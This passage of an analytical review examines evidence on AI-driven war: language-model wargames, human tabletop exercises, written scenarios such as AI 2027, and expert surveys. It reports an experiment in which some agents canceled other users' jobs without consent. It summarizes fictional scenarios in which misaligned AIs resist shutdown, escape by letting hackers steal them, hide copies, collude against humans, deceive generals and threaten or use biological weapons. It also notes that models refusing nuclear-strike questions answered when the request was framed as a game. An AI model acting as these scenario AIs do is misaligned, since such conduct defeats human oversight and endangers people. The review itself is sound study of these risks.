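Arithmetic thus explains about a third of the rise. The players also became more likely to attack: 79 of 160 (49 percent) attacked in the two-player games, compared with 149 of 240 (62 percent) in the three-player games. But about 70 percent of the rest of the rise comes from Sonnet, which went from no wars in 20 games to six. GPT-5 and Gemini already went to war so often that their rates could hardly rise. The evidence that a third rival makes each player more aggressive therefore rests largely on six games played by one model.

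More than one player attacked in 51 of the 65 three-player wars, or 78 percent, compared with 52 percent of the two-player wars. Chupilkin concludes that multipolarity makes broad escalation more likely. But if each model's players had kept their two-player attack rates and chosen independently, more than one would still have attacked in about 75 percent of the three-player wars.

The game also leaves out most of what makes three powers different from two. An attack hits everyone and ends the game, so two players cannot join forces against the third or rescue it. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), where eight models played out a dispute over Greenland, adding Russia as a spoiler reduced escalation, perhaps because a common adversary gave the allies a reason to stay together. The two results are not directly comparable, because escalation in that game meant steps such as military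 posturing, economic pressure or leaving the alliance. But they suggest that a third party's effect on escalation depends on its role as well as its presence.

Adding players can also reduce how much gets done. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave groups of 4 to 16 researchers one AI agent each and a shared computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, while a single agent acting for everyone achieved 64 percent. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent, although the larger teams faced different scenarios.

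The closest thing to aggression in this experiment was agents canceling or cutting back other users' jobs without consent. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models did this about four to seven times per game, while Opus 5 agents never did. Groups usually scored higher in games with such interference, probably because at least one agent was setting priorities. In tests with Claude models, adding a lead agent to direct the others helped at every team size. These results mildly support having a common authority over shared resources, but the agents had no weapons and little to fear from each other, so the experiment is weaker evidence about war than about wasted resources.

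### Known endings and open channels

In another of Chupilkin's conditions, two players knew that the game would last exactly ten periods. All 80 games ended in war, 60 of them in the first period. In the last period, a player has no future cooperation to protect, so it does best to attack. If both will attack in period ten, neither has a reason to hold back in period nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Some of the models wrote out this argument before attacking. Sonnet had kept the peace in every two-player game without a known ending, but it went to war in all 20 games that had one.

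An AI power might reason the same way if it knew when its rival would become too strong to resist. Real rivals rarely know such a date, so uncertainty about how long a takeoff will last could, in this one respect, make war less likely.

When two players could send each other public messages, 34 games (42.5 percent) ended in war, 33 of them in the first period. Without messages, 51 of 80 games ended in war in the first period. The content of the messages can hardly explain the difference, because players could read a message only in the period after it was written. The models apparently held back because they expected to be able to talk. Games that got through the first period almost always stayed peaceful, with or without messages.

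In some games, GPT-5 used the channel to propose a rule that players announce any attack one period ahead, but nothing enforced it.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues began much of this work in 2024 with a more elaborate game. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes how eight AI agents each played a country through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a conflict. In a policy brief for Stanford HAI, Rivera's team reports that the five models they tested tended to escalate unpredictably. The most aggressive was a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through training on human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people prefer.

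Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each turn, both players chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 available actions formed a scale from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 20 of the 21 games, all but the one GPT-5.2 played against itself, at least one side reached the use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons or a higher step on the scale. Some of the higher steps are threats of larger strikes, so the count may overstate how often the players actually used nuclear weapons.

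Each model played 12 games against the others and both sides of one game against itself. Of these 14 appearances, the share that reached each level was:

| Model | Tactical use or higher | Threat of strategic strikes or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

To represent accidents, the game sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war, the top level, only through such replacements, which happened twice. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

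GPT-5.2 played very differently when a game had a deadline. In open-ended games, it reached the tactical level 17 percent of the time and lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, it always reached that level and won six of eight. Payne acknowledges that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. Still, the result agrees with Chupilkin's finding that a known ending makes models more aggressive.

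None of the models ever made a concession, even when losing, and the rules help explain why. The side that escalates further gains territory, and a large enough gain wins the game. One side's gain is always the other's loss, so a player that concedes gets nothing in return except a lower risk of all-out war. Fearon finds war puzzling because both sides should be able to find a settlement they prefer to fighting, but the game offers almost no such settlements. Accidents in the game also only ever escalate the conflict, and the prompts describe one of the two leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk.

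The same caution applies to Payne's evidence on preventive war. In every game about a rising and a declining power, the models wrote about acting before the balance shifted. But the rising power had been told in the scenario that the opportunity might not come again.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a different result with fewer instructions. The AI players led two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a border dispute, and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. At first the players also set their own goals. They avoided war, and did so again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. League and Dawson then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

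League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the objectives a game sets rather than from the models' dispositions. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, instead point to the models' training text. Writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private.

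League and Dawson's experiment favors their explanation that objectives drive escalation, since Red became violent when its objective changed. But they ran each version only a few times and accept that they cannot rule out the alternative. Both explanations could also be true, because a model told to win may draw on what it has read about winning. If objectives do drive escalation, the two peaceful versions offer little reassurance about misaligned AI. An AI that wanted territory or energy for its own purposes would be in the same position as Red in the violent version, even if no one had assigned it that goal.

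### Human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of people raced to develop a technology. Each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a limit of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and could then end at any time.

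The researchers announced two main predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. People took about as many risks with a limit of 90 percent as with 60 percent, and those who were more cautious in a separate test did not play more safely. The effect in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of the 338 players, and it is weak. Players who were behind took more risks after a round in which both had played safe. The probability of seeing an effect at least that strong by chance was 4.8 percent in one version of the analysis and 11.3 percent in another.

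The opponent's previous move was the strongest predictor of a player's choice. People tended to take risks after their opponent did, and were more likely to switch to safe play after their opponent made a safe move. This is some evidence that visible restraint by one side can lead the other to hold back, a possibility that Tan's model of the race leaves out. But an unsafe choice in this experiment endangered only the player who made it, so the results don't show how people would behave if one player's gamble could ruin both.

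CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a 2023 experiment on whether uncertainty about a rival's AI leads to escalation. The 29 players each had at least ten years of experience in national security. They responded to a crisis in which a nuclear-armed rival threatened and then attacked their ally. CSIS randomly chose which players would know how the rival's AI compared with their own. The rival followed a script and escalated whatever the players did.

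The two groups behaved alike in most respects. They used similar mixtures of diplomacy, economic pressure and force, and their estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation did not differ significantly. The main difference came in the third round, after the rival attacked both countries with conventional weapons. Players who knew about the rival's AI chose limited strikes, while players unaware of it hit back harder, though still without nuclear weapons. Some of the unaware players argued that a stronger blow would end the crisis sooner.

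This result fits the theory that private information makes war more likely, but the evidence is weak. CSIS reports six main comparisons, and only this one was statistically significant. If the six were independent and AI made no difference to any of them, there would still be a 26 percent chance of at least one significant result. The players also discussed the crisis in groups, so one persuasive person could have influenced a whole group.

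A few experiments compare people with language models. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), both people and models chose more severe actions in the second round of a crisis than in the first. Some of the escalation in these games is therefore probably a reaction to events in the scenarios, which affect every player.

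### From role-play to future AI powers

Small changes to a prompt can change what a model does in these games. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the option of destroying a rival that could not retaliate, and varied only the language of the prompt. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), some models recommended the strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The benchmark paper also cites evidence that models' decisions change when a crisis is reworded or simply run again. A figure such as Payne's 95 percent therefore applies only to the models and game tested, and cannot be used to estimate how often AI powers would use nuclear weapons.

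It is also unclear whether a move in a game shows what a model would do with real weapons. Several of the nine models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer direct questions about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the prompt presented the strike as a move in an academic game. They may have treated the launch as fiction, in which case the games exaggerate the danger. But someone who wanted a model's help with a real attack could also describe the attack as a game.

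Panda and Reddie argue that games between language models provide data about language models, not people. *Bias Cascade* (2026) supports this with simulated social experiments in which models failed to reproduce human behavior that they had predicted correctly. This is a serious objection to using such games to forecast what governments would do. It matters less for studying AI systems that advise governments or act for themselves, because the AI's behavior is then part of what is being studied.

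The larger problem with applying these results to advanced AI systems is that those systems will differ from the models tested. Developers have already replaced the models Payne tested, and a superintelligence might find options that are not on any game's menu of actions. Today's models also lose nothing when their side loses, and in most of these games the prompt sets their goals. The games can show how a model pursues a goal it is given, but they reveal little about what goals a future AI would have or what it would risk to achieve them.

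Restraint in one setting did not carry over to another, which is the most useful result for anyone judging an AI adviser. Sonnet kept the peace in all 20 of its basic two-player games but in none of the 20 with a known ending, and GPT-5.2 changed almost as much when it faced a deadline. A government that tested its adviser only in open-ended crises could judge it safe and then rely on it in a crisis with an ultimatum. Payne therefore recommends testing models under different time pressures as well as in different scenarios.

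## Tabletop exercises with human decision-makers

Language models may not behave as officials would, so researchers also have people act out imagined AI crises. In a tabletop exercise, each player or team takes a role, such as the Chinese government or an American AI company. A referee describes the situation, the players choose their actions, and the referee decides what happens next.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. About an hour in, the game's imaginary 2026 was close to a showdown between two nuclear powers. Only the players' choice of an embargo is evidence of how people behave, because the moderator decided that the embargo raised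 the risk of war.

### RAND's "Day After AGI"

By October 2025, RAND had run its "Day After AGI" exercises 52 times with nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven of RAND. Players had spent a total of more than 1,400 hours in them. Each run lasts two hours, so the average run had about 13 players.

Some groups play the senior officials who advise the president on national security, while others answer as themselves. In the first turn they receive intelligence reports about a crisis, question an expert and recommend a response. In the second turn they learn how the crisis has developed and advise the president again. RAND writes the scenario beforehand, so the exercises collect advice but don't test whether following it would lead to war. Girven describes the goal of the exercises as preparedness rather than prediction.

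RAND ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times. It begins with reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have reached AGI already and asks for government support. Predd and colleagues found that players who expected AGI to give its first owner a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players who worried more about dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

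This fits Van Evera's finding that leaders' beliefs matter more than the actual military balance. But a player who already distrusted China may have found the argument for a first-mover advantage more convincing, in which case the belief did not cause the aggressive advice. RAND did not assign beliefs at random. In its 2023 games, CSIS did randomly choose which players would know about the rival's AI.

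The players in Two Moonshots also could not quickly check the Chinese timetable or the company's claim. If officials react to an announcement before they can check it, a company that exaggerates its progress to win government support could worsen a foreign crisis.

Robot Insurgency, an exercise RAND ran four times, begins with a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in the game, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control caused it and are spreading through computer networks worldwide. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report that players favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. For example, a government that retaliated against China might lose the Chinese help it needed to remove the agents from networks in China.

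Identifying the attacker would also require help from outside the government. Smith and colleagues note that most AI experts work for private companies, and that officials would depend on the owners of the affected networks to learn what the AI was doing. Governments in RAND's European exercises similarly relied on whatever the AI's developer chose to tell them, and international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*).

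### Intelligence Rising

The Paris game was a session of Intelligence Rising, which simulates a whole race toward AI powerful enough to transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what three referees learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

Players usually form four teams representing the United States, China, and a technology company from each country. Each turn, a team takes up to two actions of its own invention and divides its research effort among possible technologies. Teams commit to their choices before seeing what the others have done, and they can keep some choices secret. A team can win by safely developing the most advanced AI, or by staying well ahead of the others in military power, cyber power, political influence or money.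 Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if any team deploys the most advanced AI without making it safe.

The four teams tend to form two blocs. The Chinese government and the Chinese company often act together from the start. American companies usually side with their government but are more likely than the Chinese company to deceive it. The companies race each other, tell governments that safety matters, and put off most safety work until late in the game.

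In "quite a few games", the bloc that is behind attacks the leader to stop it from getting the most advanced AI. For example, China and Tencent might launch a joint cyberattack on Alphabet's research. Followers in the models of preventive war behave the same way when they expect their position to become much worse. A race inside one country can also provoke another. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that China is more likely to use force when two American companies race each other and neglect safety.

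Late in the game, one bloc often leads in AI research while the other leads in cyber power. The second bloc can then steal what the first has developed, sometimes on the last turn. Even companies and states that pool their defenses can lose their secrets, depending on the dice. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, such a theft would cut the lag to almost nothing just before the leader planned to use its advantage.

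Armed force usually matters only near the end of a game. When it comes up earlier, the cause is generally Taiwan or a naval blockade of China, and a loss of chips slows AI progress without stopping it. In a few games, players used nuclear weapons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that building up military power can be less destabilizing than building up cyber power. They suggest this may be because teams build up armies in public but can prepare cyberattacks in secret. This fits the theory that private information makes war more likely, although players also seemed to regard cyberattacks as more acceptable than armed attacks.

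Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI together. When teams did reach one, the referee could ask each team privately whether it would comply. The referee made cheating harder if the teams had put more effort into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. Races often led to talks near the end, but under time pressure the two governments usually failed to find terms that satisfied both. The best results came from games in which players recognized the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and agreed on strict inspections.

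In the preprint of the study, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) write that refereeing made them much more concerned about a direct military conflict over AI. It also made them more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states.

### Games in which people play the AIs

The AI Futures Project runs exercises in which a person plays the AI systems. This player draws the AIs' goals at random from a range that includes aligned, misaligned and mixed goals. Other players represent governments, leading AI companies and people who work on AI safety.

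In one of these games, an American government that took the dangers very seriously led an international agreement to pause AI development. The pause succeeded and humans won easily. In another, China was the cautious and competent power, and the AIs won easily.

The difference came largely from bargaining power. When the United States proposed a pause, China had good reason to accept almost any terms that gave it a share of the future, because it expected to lose the race otherwise. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In the other game, when China wanted the pause, it had little to offer an American government that expected to win. That game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to catch up in computing power. Kokotajlo, who works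 on the project, thought China could have played more aggressively, for example by pushing hard for a deal early.

In the second game, conventional missiles destroyed many of the world's data centers, which made Taiwan's chip factories more valuable. Suppose Taiwan makes 1 million advanced chips a month and the world already has 60 million. A month's production adds less than 2 percent to the total. If strikes destroy 40 million chips, it adds 5 percent, so whoever controls the factories can overtake a rival much sooner. An attack meant to slow the AI race could therefore give both sides a new reason to fight over Taiwan.

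The AIs in that game used conflicts between people to gain influence, and AIs with different instructions often came into conflict. There were thousands or millions of AI factions, but the five largest controlled about 90 percent of the world's computing power and money. This suggests that the number of AI systems may matter less than how computing power is divided among them.

### How often the games end in war

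No series has published a count of how many of its games ended in war, a lasting treaty or an AI takeover. RAND's exercises end with advice to the president, so they don't produce such outcomes. The other two series offer only rough descriptions and single examples:

| Outcome | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or war | The side that is behind attacks in "quite a few" games; nuclear weapons in a few | Missile strikes on data centers in one game |
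| Treaty | Few agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly, and teams often cheat | Rapid upheaval followed by a broad treaty "quite often"; a successful pause in one game |
| Unsafe AI or AI takeover | Usually depends on dice | AIs won one game and humans won another |

Kokotajlo made the remark about treaties in comments on the AI Futures Project's scenario about competing AIs, in which months of upheaval are followed by a "Grand Treaty". He thought this seemed too fast and too optimistic, but took the idea seriously because similar things had happened in the exercises. He also thought the United States might have kept racing and won, or that there might have been a third world war.

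Lasting agreements appear to be more common in the AI Futures Project's games than in Intelligence Rising, but these descriptions are too vague to show by how much. "Quite a few" of 43 games could mean ten or twenty, an attack rate of 23 or 47 percent. The games also differ in their starting points, rules and players, any of which could make a treaty easier to reach.

### Results that come from the rules

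Some of the results in Intelligence Rising follow from its rules. Several teams often complete the most advanced AI on the same final turn. Each then rolls separately to determine whether its AI is safe, and a single failure is enough for a bad ending. If each AI had an 80 percent chance of being safe, the chance that all were safe would be 64 percent with two teams and 51 percent with three. The danger grows with the number of teams because of the designers' assumptions, so the game gives no independent support to models in which more AI developers mean more risk.

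The finding that governments can nationalize companies more easily in China than in the United States has the same problem, because referees make an American team pass extra tests that represent opposition in Congress or the courts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that military conflict never improved the ending, because it destroyed data centers, killed people, set back research, and made teams rush. That is reasonable, but the referees who reported this result had also decided what each war would destroy.

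The players' decisions to attack or cheat are better evidence because nobody required them, though the rules encouraged these choices by letting a team win through military or cyber power alone. Attacks and broken agreements were common near the end of a session, perhaps because players had little time left to suffer the consequences. Chupilkin's language models likewise became much more aggressive when the last period was known in advance. But the most advanced AI is also closest at the end of a game, so a real government might have the same reason to attack. Running some games for a few turns after the first team succeeds would help separate the two explanations.

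### Who plays and who judges

The players in Intelligence Rising were not typical of the people who would make these decisions. In at least 25 of the 43 games, most participants worked on AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, and many people in that movement worry about AI. Players with this background know the subject well, but they may expect a race to end in disaster and play accordingly.

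Probably few of the people who played China's leaders knew them well. Of the games played at least partly in person, 21 were in Britain, seven in the United States, and none in China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw more negotiations near the end of games when players portrayed American and Chinese leaders more realistically, so unrealistic portrayals may make the games look more warlike than they should.

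RAND has recruited more people with government experience. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises about an AI-generated virus, whose 119 participants were senior officials, analysts and subject experts. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of Congress from both parties played Washington against an AI agent that played Beijing. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. This makes the opponent less dependent on one American player's guesses, but the training could include only discovered operations, so China's most successful ones may be missing.

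All three Intelligence Rising referees helped design the game and co-wrote the study. They discussed their games with each other along the way, so their agreement about the main patterns is weaker evidence than agreement among independent observers. They had completed written forms for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. Since people tend to remember dramatic events, the study may overstate how often games ended in open conflict.

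Even careful records of a few games would leave wide uncertainty about the chance of war. If that chance were 39 percent per game, six games in a row would still pass without a war about 5 percent of the time. For 43 games in a row to pass without a war equally often, the chance would have to be about 7 percent per game, assuming the games were independent. Games that share rules and referees provide less information than the same number of independent games, and running more of them would not correct a mistake in the rules.

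With no lives at stake, human players could also be too willing to attack, or willing to accept a treaty that a real leader would reject for fear of losing power. Playing a superintelligence is even harder, because the player can use only strategies that a human can think of. The referee has to decide whether the AI could persuade a president or break into a weapons network, often without any real example. Overestimating these abilities will make AIs win too often, and underestimating them will make treaties look safer than they are.

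## Written scenarios and probability estimates

A tabletop exercise ends after a few hours, so the players see few of the consequences of their decisions. A written scenario can follow a crisis for years and explain each step, but its writer decides what everyone does.

### The race in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote the best-known scenario of this kind, *AI 2027* (2025). They started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next. They scrapped the result and started over many times until they had a version they found plausible. They describe much of it as guesswork.

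The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By August 2027, American companies have 70 percent of the world's computing power for AI and China has 10 percent. DeepCent is two months behind, and the gap is likely to grow because AI speeds up OpenBrain's research 25-fold and DeepCent's only tenfold. Both governments consider using force. The Pentagon draws up plans to attack Chinese data centers, and hawks in Beijing want to move against Taiwan, which makes more than 80 percent of American AI chips. China also tries to start arms control talks, but American diplomats are not interested.

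In September, OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and secretly has goals of its own. After a warning about it leaks to the press, a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using it. The story then splits into two endings.

In the first ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than OpenBrain. China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, but the president refuses because America is winning. In 2028, Agent-5 convinces American generals that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same argument about America in Beijing. Both countries let AI run new industrial zones, and by 2029 they have swarms of insect-sized drones, new missiles and interceptors.

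In this ending, the two countries never go to war, because their AIs have already agreed to support each other against humans. The AIs propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Consensus-1 inherits the goals of its two misaligned designers, though people believe it wants both countries to flourish. In mid-2030, it finds that people are in the way of its factories and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

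In the *AI 2027* ending where the committee slows down, OpenBrain gives up Agent-4 and loses its lead. But the government has given it other American companies' computing power, so it has five times as much as DeepCent. China considers going to war if it cannot get a mutual slowdown. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international inspectorate, but do nothing. OpenBrain's next AI then offers the president three options: hold back and lose the race, try to win it and risk nuclear war, or compromise. The president tries to win, expecting that if war breaks out, there will probably be time to make a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons.

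The AIs again settle the matter. In July 2028, the Chinese AI secretly tells its aligned American counterpart, Safer-4, that it cares nothing for China. They agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space and the Chinese AI will get the rest, including a few extra percent for letting the United States overthrow the Chinese government. Consensus-1 enforces both this bargain and a public treaty that conceals it. In 2030, a bloodless coup ends Communist rule in China.

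### Replacing the chips

Consensus-1 can enforce a treaty because both countries gradually replace their AI chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1. Suppose each country has 100 units of computing power and has replaced 30 percent of it. A country that broke the treaty would have 70 units on its side against 130, which includes 30 of its own and all 100 of its rival's. Once both had replaced 60 percent, it would have 40 units against 160.

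This protects the weaker country less well at the start. Suppose the United States had 500 units and China had 100. If the United States broke the treaty after replacing 30 percent of its chips, it would have 350 units to China's 250. The two sides would be even only when the United States had replaced 40 percent. China would therefore have good reason to insist that the United States replace that much before China gave up any chips. The calculation treats computing power as military strength and ignores nuclear weapons, which would give China some protection in the meantime.

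### Several AIs competing for control

The AI Futures Project's story from early 2026 changes two main assumptions of *AI 2027*. OpenBrain's American rivals were 3 to 9 months behind in the original, but in the new story two of them, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only one month behind. The second change is that Agent-4 resists when people try to shut it down. Smaller changes make alignment slightly easier, the American government more competent and AI more persuasive, but takeoff is still fast.

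Competition leads the companies to release powerful models early. A NeuroMorph model removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. The deaths make the public and the government quicker to act when they learn that Agent-4 may be misaligned.

Agent-4 expects this and prepares to escape. It could copy itself out of OpenBrain's computers, but it would then have little computing power and no allies, so it lets Chinese hackers steal it instead. China's leading model, Deep-1, is also misaligned, and the two join forces. With Agent-4's help, Deep-1 improves so much that DeepCent renames it Deep-2.

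The president orders OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4, and China stops running its copies too. By then Agent-4 has hidden other copies of itself in cryptocurrency-mining farms and small data centers around the world. In November 2027, it publishes itself online and offers its services to the leaders of several dozen countries, warning that the United States wants to dominate them. The United States offers to share 15 percent of its AI computing power with countries that accept inspections. More than a dozen, including Russia, India, Brazil and Iran, refuse and start using Agent-4. Many governments let it choose targets for drones and cruise missiles, and it hacks into other governments' military software. It fails to break into any country's nuclear command system.

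On December 4, an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data center in the United Arab Emirates to slow American progress. Russia and China warn that they might use nuclear weapons if the United States continues. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would welcome a world war, because they estimate only a 10 percent chance of taking over, and much of that chance depends on people fighting each other. But the United States limits its response to destroying much of Iran's drone infrastructure.

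Agent-4 and Deep-2 then approach Elara-3, the aligned AI that advises the American government. They threaten to use the conventional and biological weapons they control, and offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of space. The three agree that Deep-2 will get 50 percent of space, Agent-4 will get 25 percent, and Elara-3 will manage the remaining 25 percent for the United States and its allies. They design a Consensus-1 to enforce both this division and a public arms control treaty. Making enough of the new chips takes nearly a year. During that time, governments shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. The deal holds, and people eventually settle their quarter of space.

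### Why the AIs settle

Agent-4 and Deep-2 are about to become much weaker than Elara-3 because the United States has far more computing power. In models of preventive war, this shift in power is a reason to attack immediately. The two AIs can settle because Consensus-1 will bind Elara-3 to the agreement even after Elara-3 becomes strong enough to break it. If nobody could build an AI like Consensus-1, or check that it would enforce the agreement, the same shift in power could lead to war.

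The division of space also depends on how much Elara-3 cares about people. Suppose the two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2, would have a 10 percent chance of winning a war, and Elara-3 would otherwise win. If neither side cared about the destruction, fighting would be worth only about 10 percent of space to the misaligned AIs, yet they get 75 percent in the story. If both sides valued every part of space equally and split the gains from peace equally, Elara-3 would have to consider the deaths in a war 1.3 times as bad as losing all of space (0.10 + 1.3/2 = 0.75). It could care somewhat less and still accept, because in the story it also prefers a small certain share to a gamble. An AI that served living people might well value their lives this highly, but two AIs that cared about nobody would have less to lose by fighting.

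The settlement also depends on American leaders taking Elara-3's advice and limiting their retaliation against Iran. Inspectors need technology for checking data centers, and the author notes that the inspections work only because people had invested in them beforehand. The deal must then survive until the new chips are ready. If it had a 5 percent chance of collapsing each month, it would have a 54 percent chance of lasting a year.

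In a note to the story, the author accepts that the deal might fail. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would then try to take over, and a world war would follow. The author found it hard to predict which outcome was more likely and chose the one where the deal holds "in large part because it is more tractable to model", so the peaceful ending is not evidence that peace is more likely than war.

The similar endings of the two stories also do not support each other much. The author first tried to do without Consensus-1, then tried a version that protected the interests of many nations, and ran into problems with both. The final version borrows the idea from *AI 2027*, and the author does not know whether the resemblance reflects something real about the world or a lack of imagination.

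### What a story can establish

Writing a detailed story can expose a step that doesn't make sense. Kokotajlo admits that Agent-4 accepting being shut down was a flaw in *AI 2027*, which the later story corrects. A reader of the later story doubted another step, arguing that four hospital deaths would be in the news for a day and that it might take about 10,000 to change policy. Such objections are useful because people can compare a specific claim with the response to past accidents.

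A plausible story can be very unlikely. If it has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about an 11 percent chance of happening. But the outcome it describes may be much more likely than any one story about it, because other sequences could lead there.

A scenario can also describe an event that later happens for a different reason. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers in March 2026 resembled the one in the scenario, but Iran was not trying to stop superintelligence.

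The later parts of these stories are the least reliable. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare predicting the strategy of an AI smarter than people to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They wrote the first ending of *AI 2027* without aiming for any particular outcome. In the second, they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation, which they found harder to write. The second ending is therefore weaker evidence about what would happen if the committee chose to slow down.

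Stories may affect the events they describe. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox write that millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including Vice President JD Vance. Officials who conclude from it that a lead of a few months decides the outcome might race harder or consider a preventive attack, while others might work harder for a treaty. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they don't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hope the events in their scenario never happen.

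*AI 2040*, a later scenario by the team behind *AI 2027*, describes the outcome the team would prefer. The United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway AI progress, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of cautious work. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would have several companies in several countries develop AI slowly and safely. The world would stay multipolar, but the powers would have much more time to negotiate than in *AI 2027*. The scenario is a recommendation and does not indicate how likely governments are to agree.

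A set of short scenarios covers more possibilities in less detail. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), describes eight futures. A summary on geopolitic.ro (2025) outlines three. In "Cold War 2", many actors develop AGI and America's rivals, especially China, gain strength. In "The New '90s", development is centralized and the United States pulls ahead. In "The Corked Bottle", a large AI malfunction leads the world to stop developing AGI. The first two illustrate how the number of developers could affect the balance of power. Listing eight futures does not imply that they are equally likely.

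This literature more often warns of war than describes how one would unfold. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report, lists war caused by competition between AI superpowers among the risks governments should prepare for. CNAS warns that the race to AGI could make military conflict more likely in several ways. One story mentions a world war only in a note, as a possibility if a deal between AIs collapsed, and doesn't say how the war would unfold or who would survive it.

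### Surveys of war and catastrophe

The available probability estimates measure different things. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked researchers in AI safety and governance to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to have caused it. The survey defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

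One scenario was a war between humans that developments in AI had made worse. The catastrophe had to result from people's deliberate actions, such as using nuclear or AI-enabled weapons, and would not have happened without those developments. For each of the five scenarios, the median estimate was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the mean was between 15 and 18 percent.

These figures are much higher than the respondents' implied chance of such a war. Someone who thought that AI had a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that war would be the cause in 12 percent of cases, would put the chance of an existential catastrophe through war at 1.2 percent. A war that killed a billion people would not count as an existential catastrophe if humanity later recovered.

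The estimates are also old and uncertain. Clarke and colleagues sent the survey to 135 researchers in August 2020 and received 75 responses. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (complete certainty). For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 percent or higher. The survey's definition of a catastrophe due to AI was broad enough to include a nuclear war that a well-aligned AGI could have prevented had it been built in time. One respondent remembered being unsure whether to count such cases.

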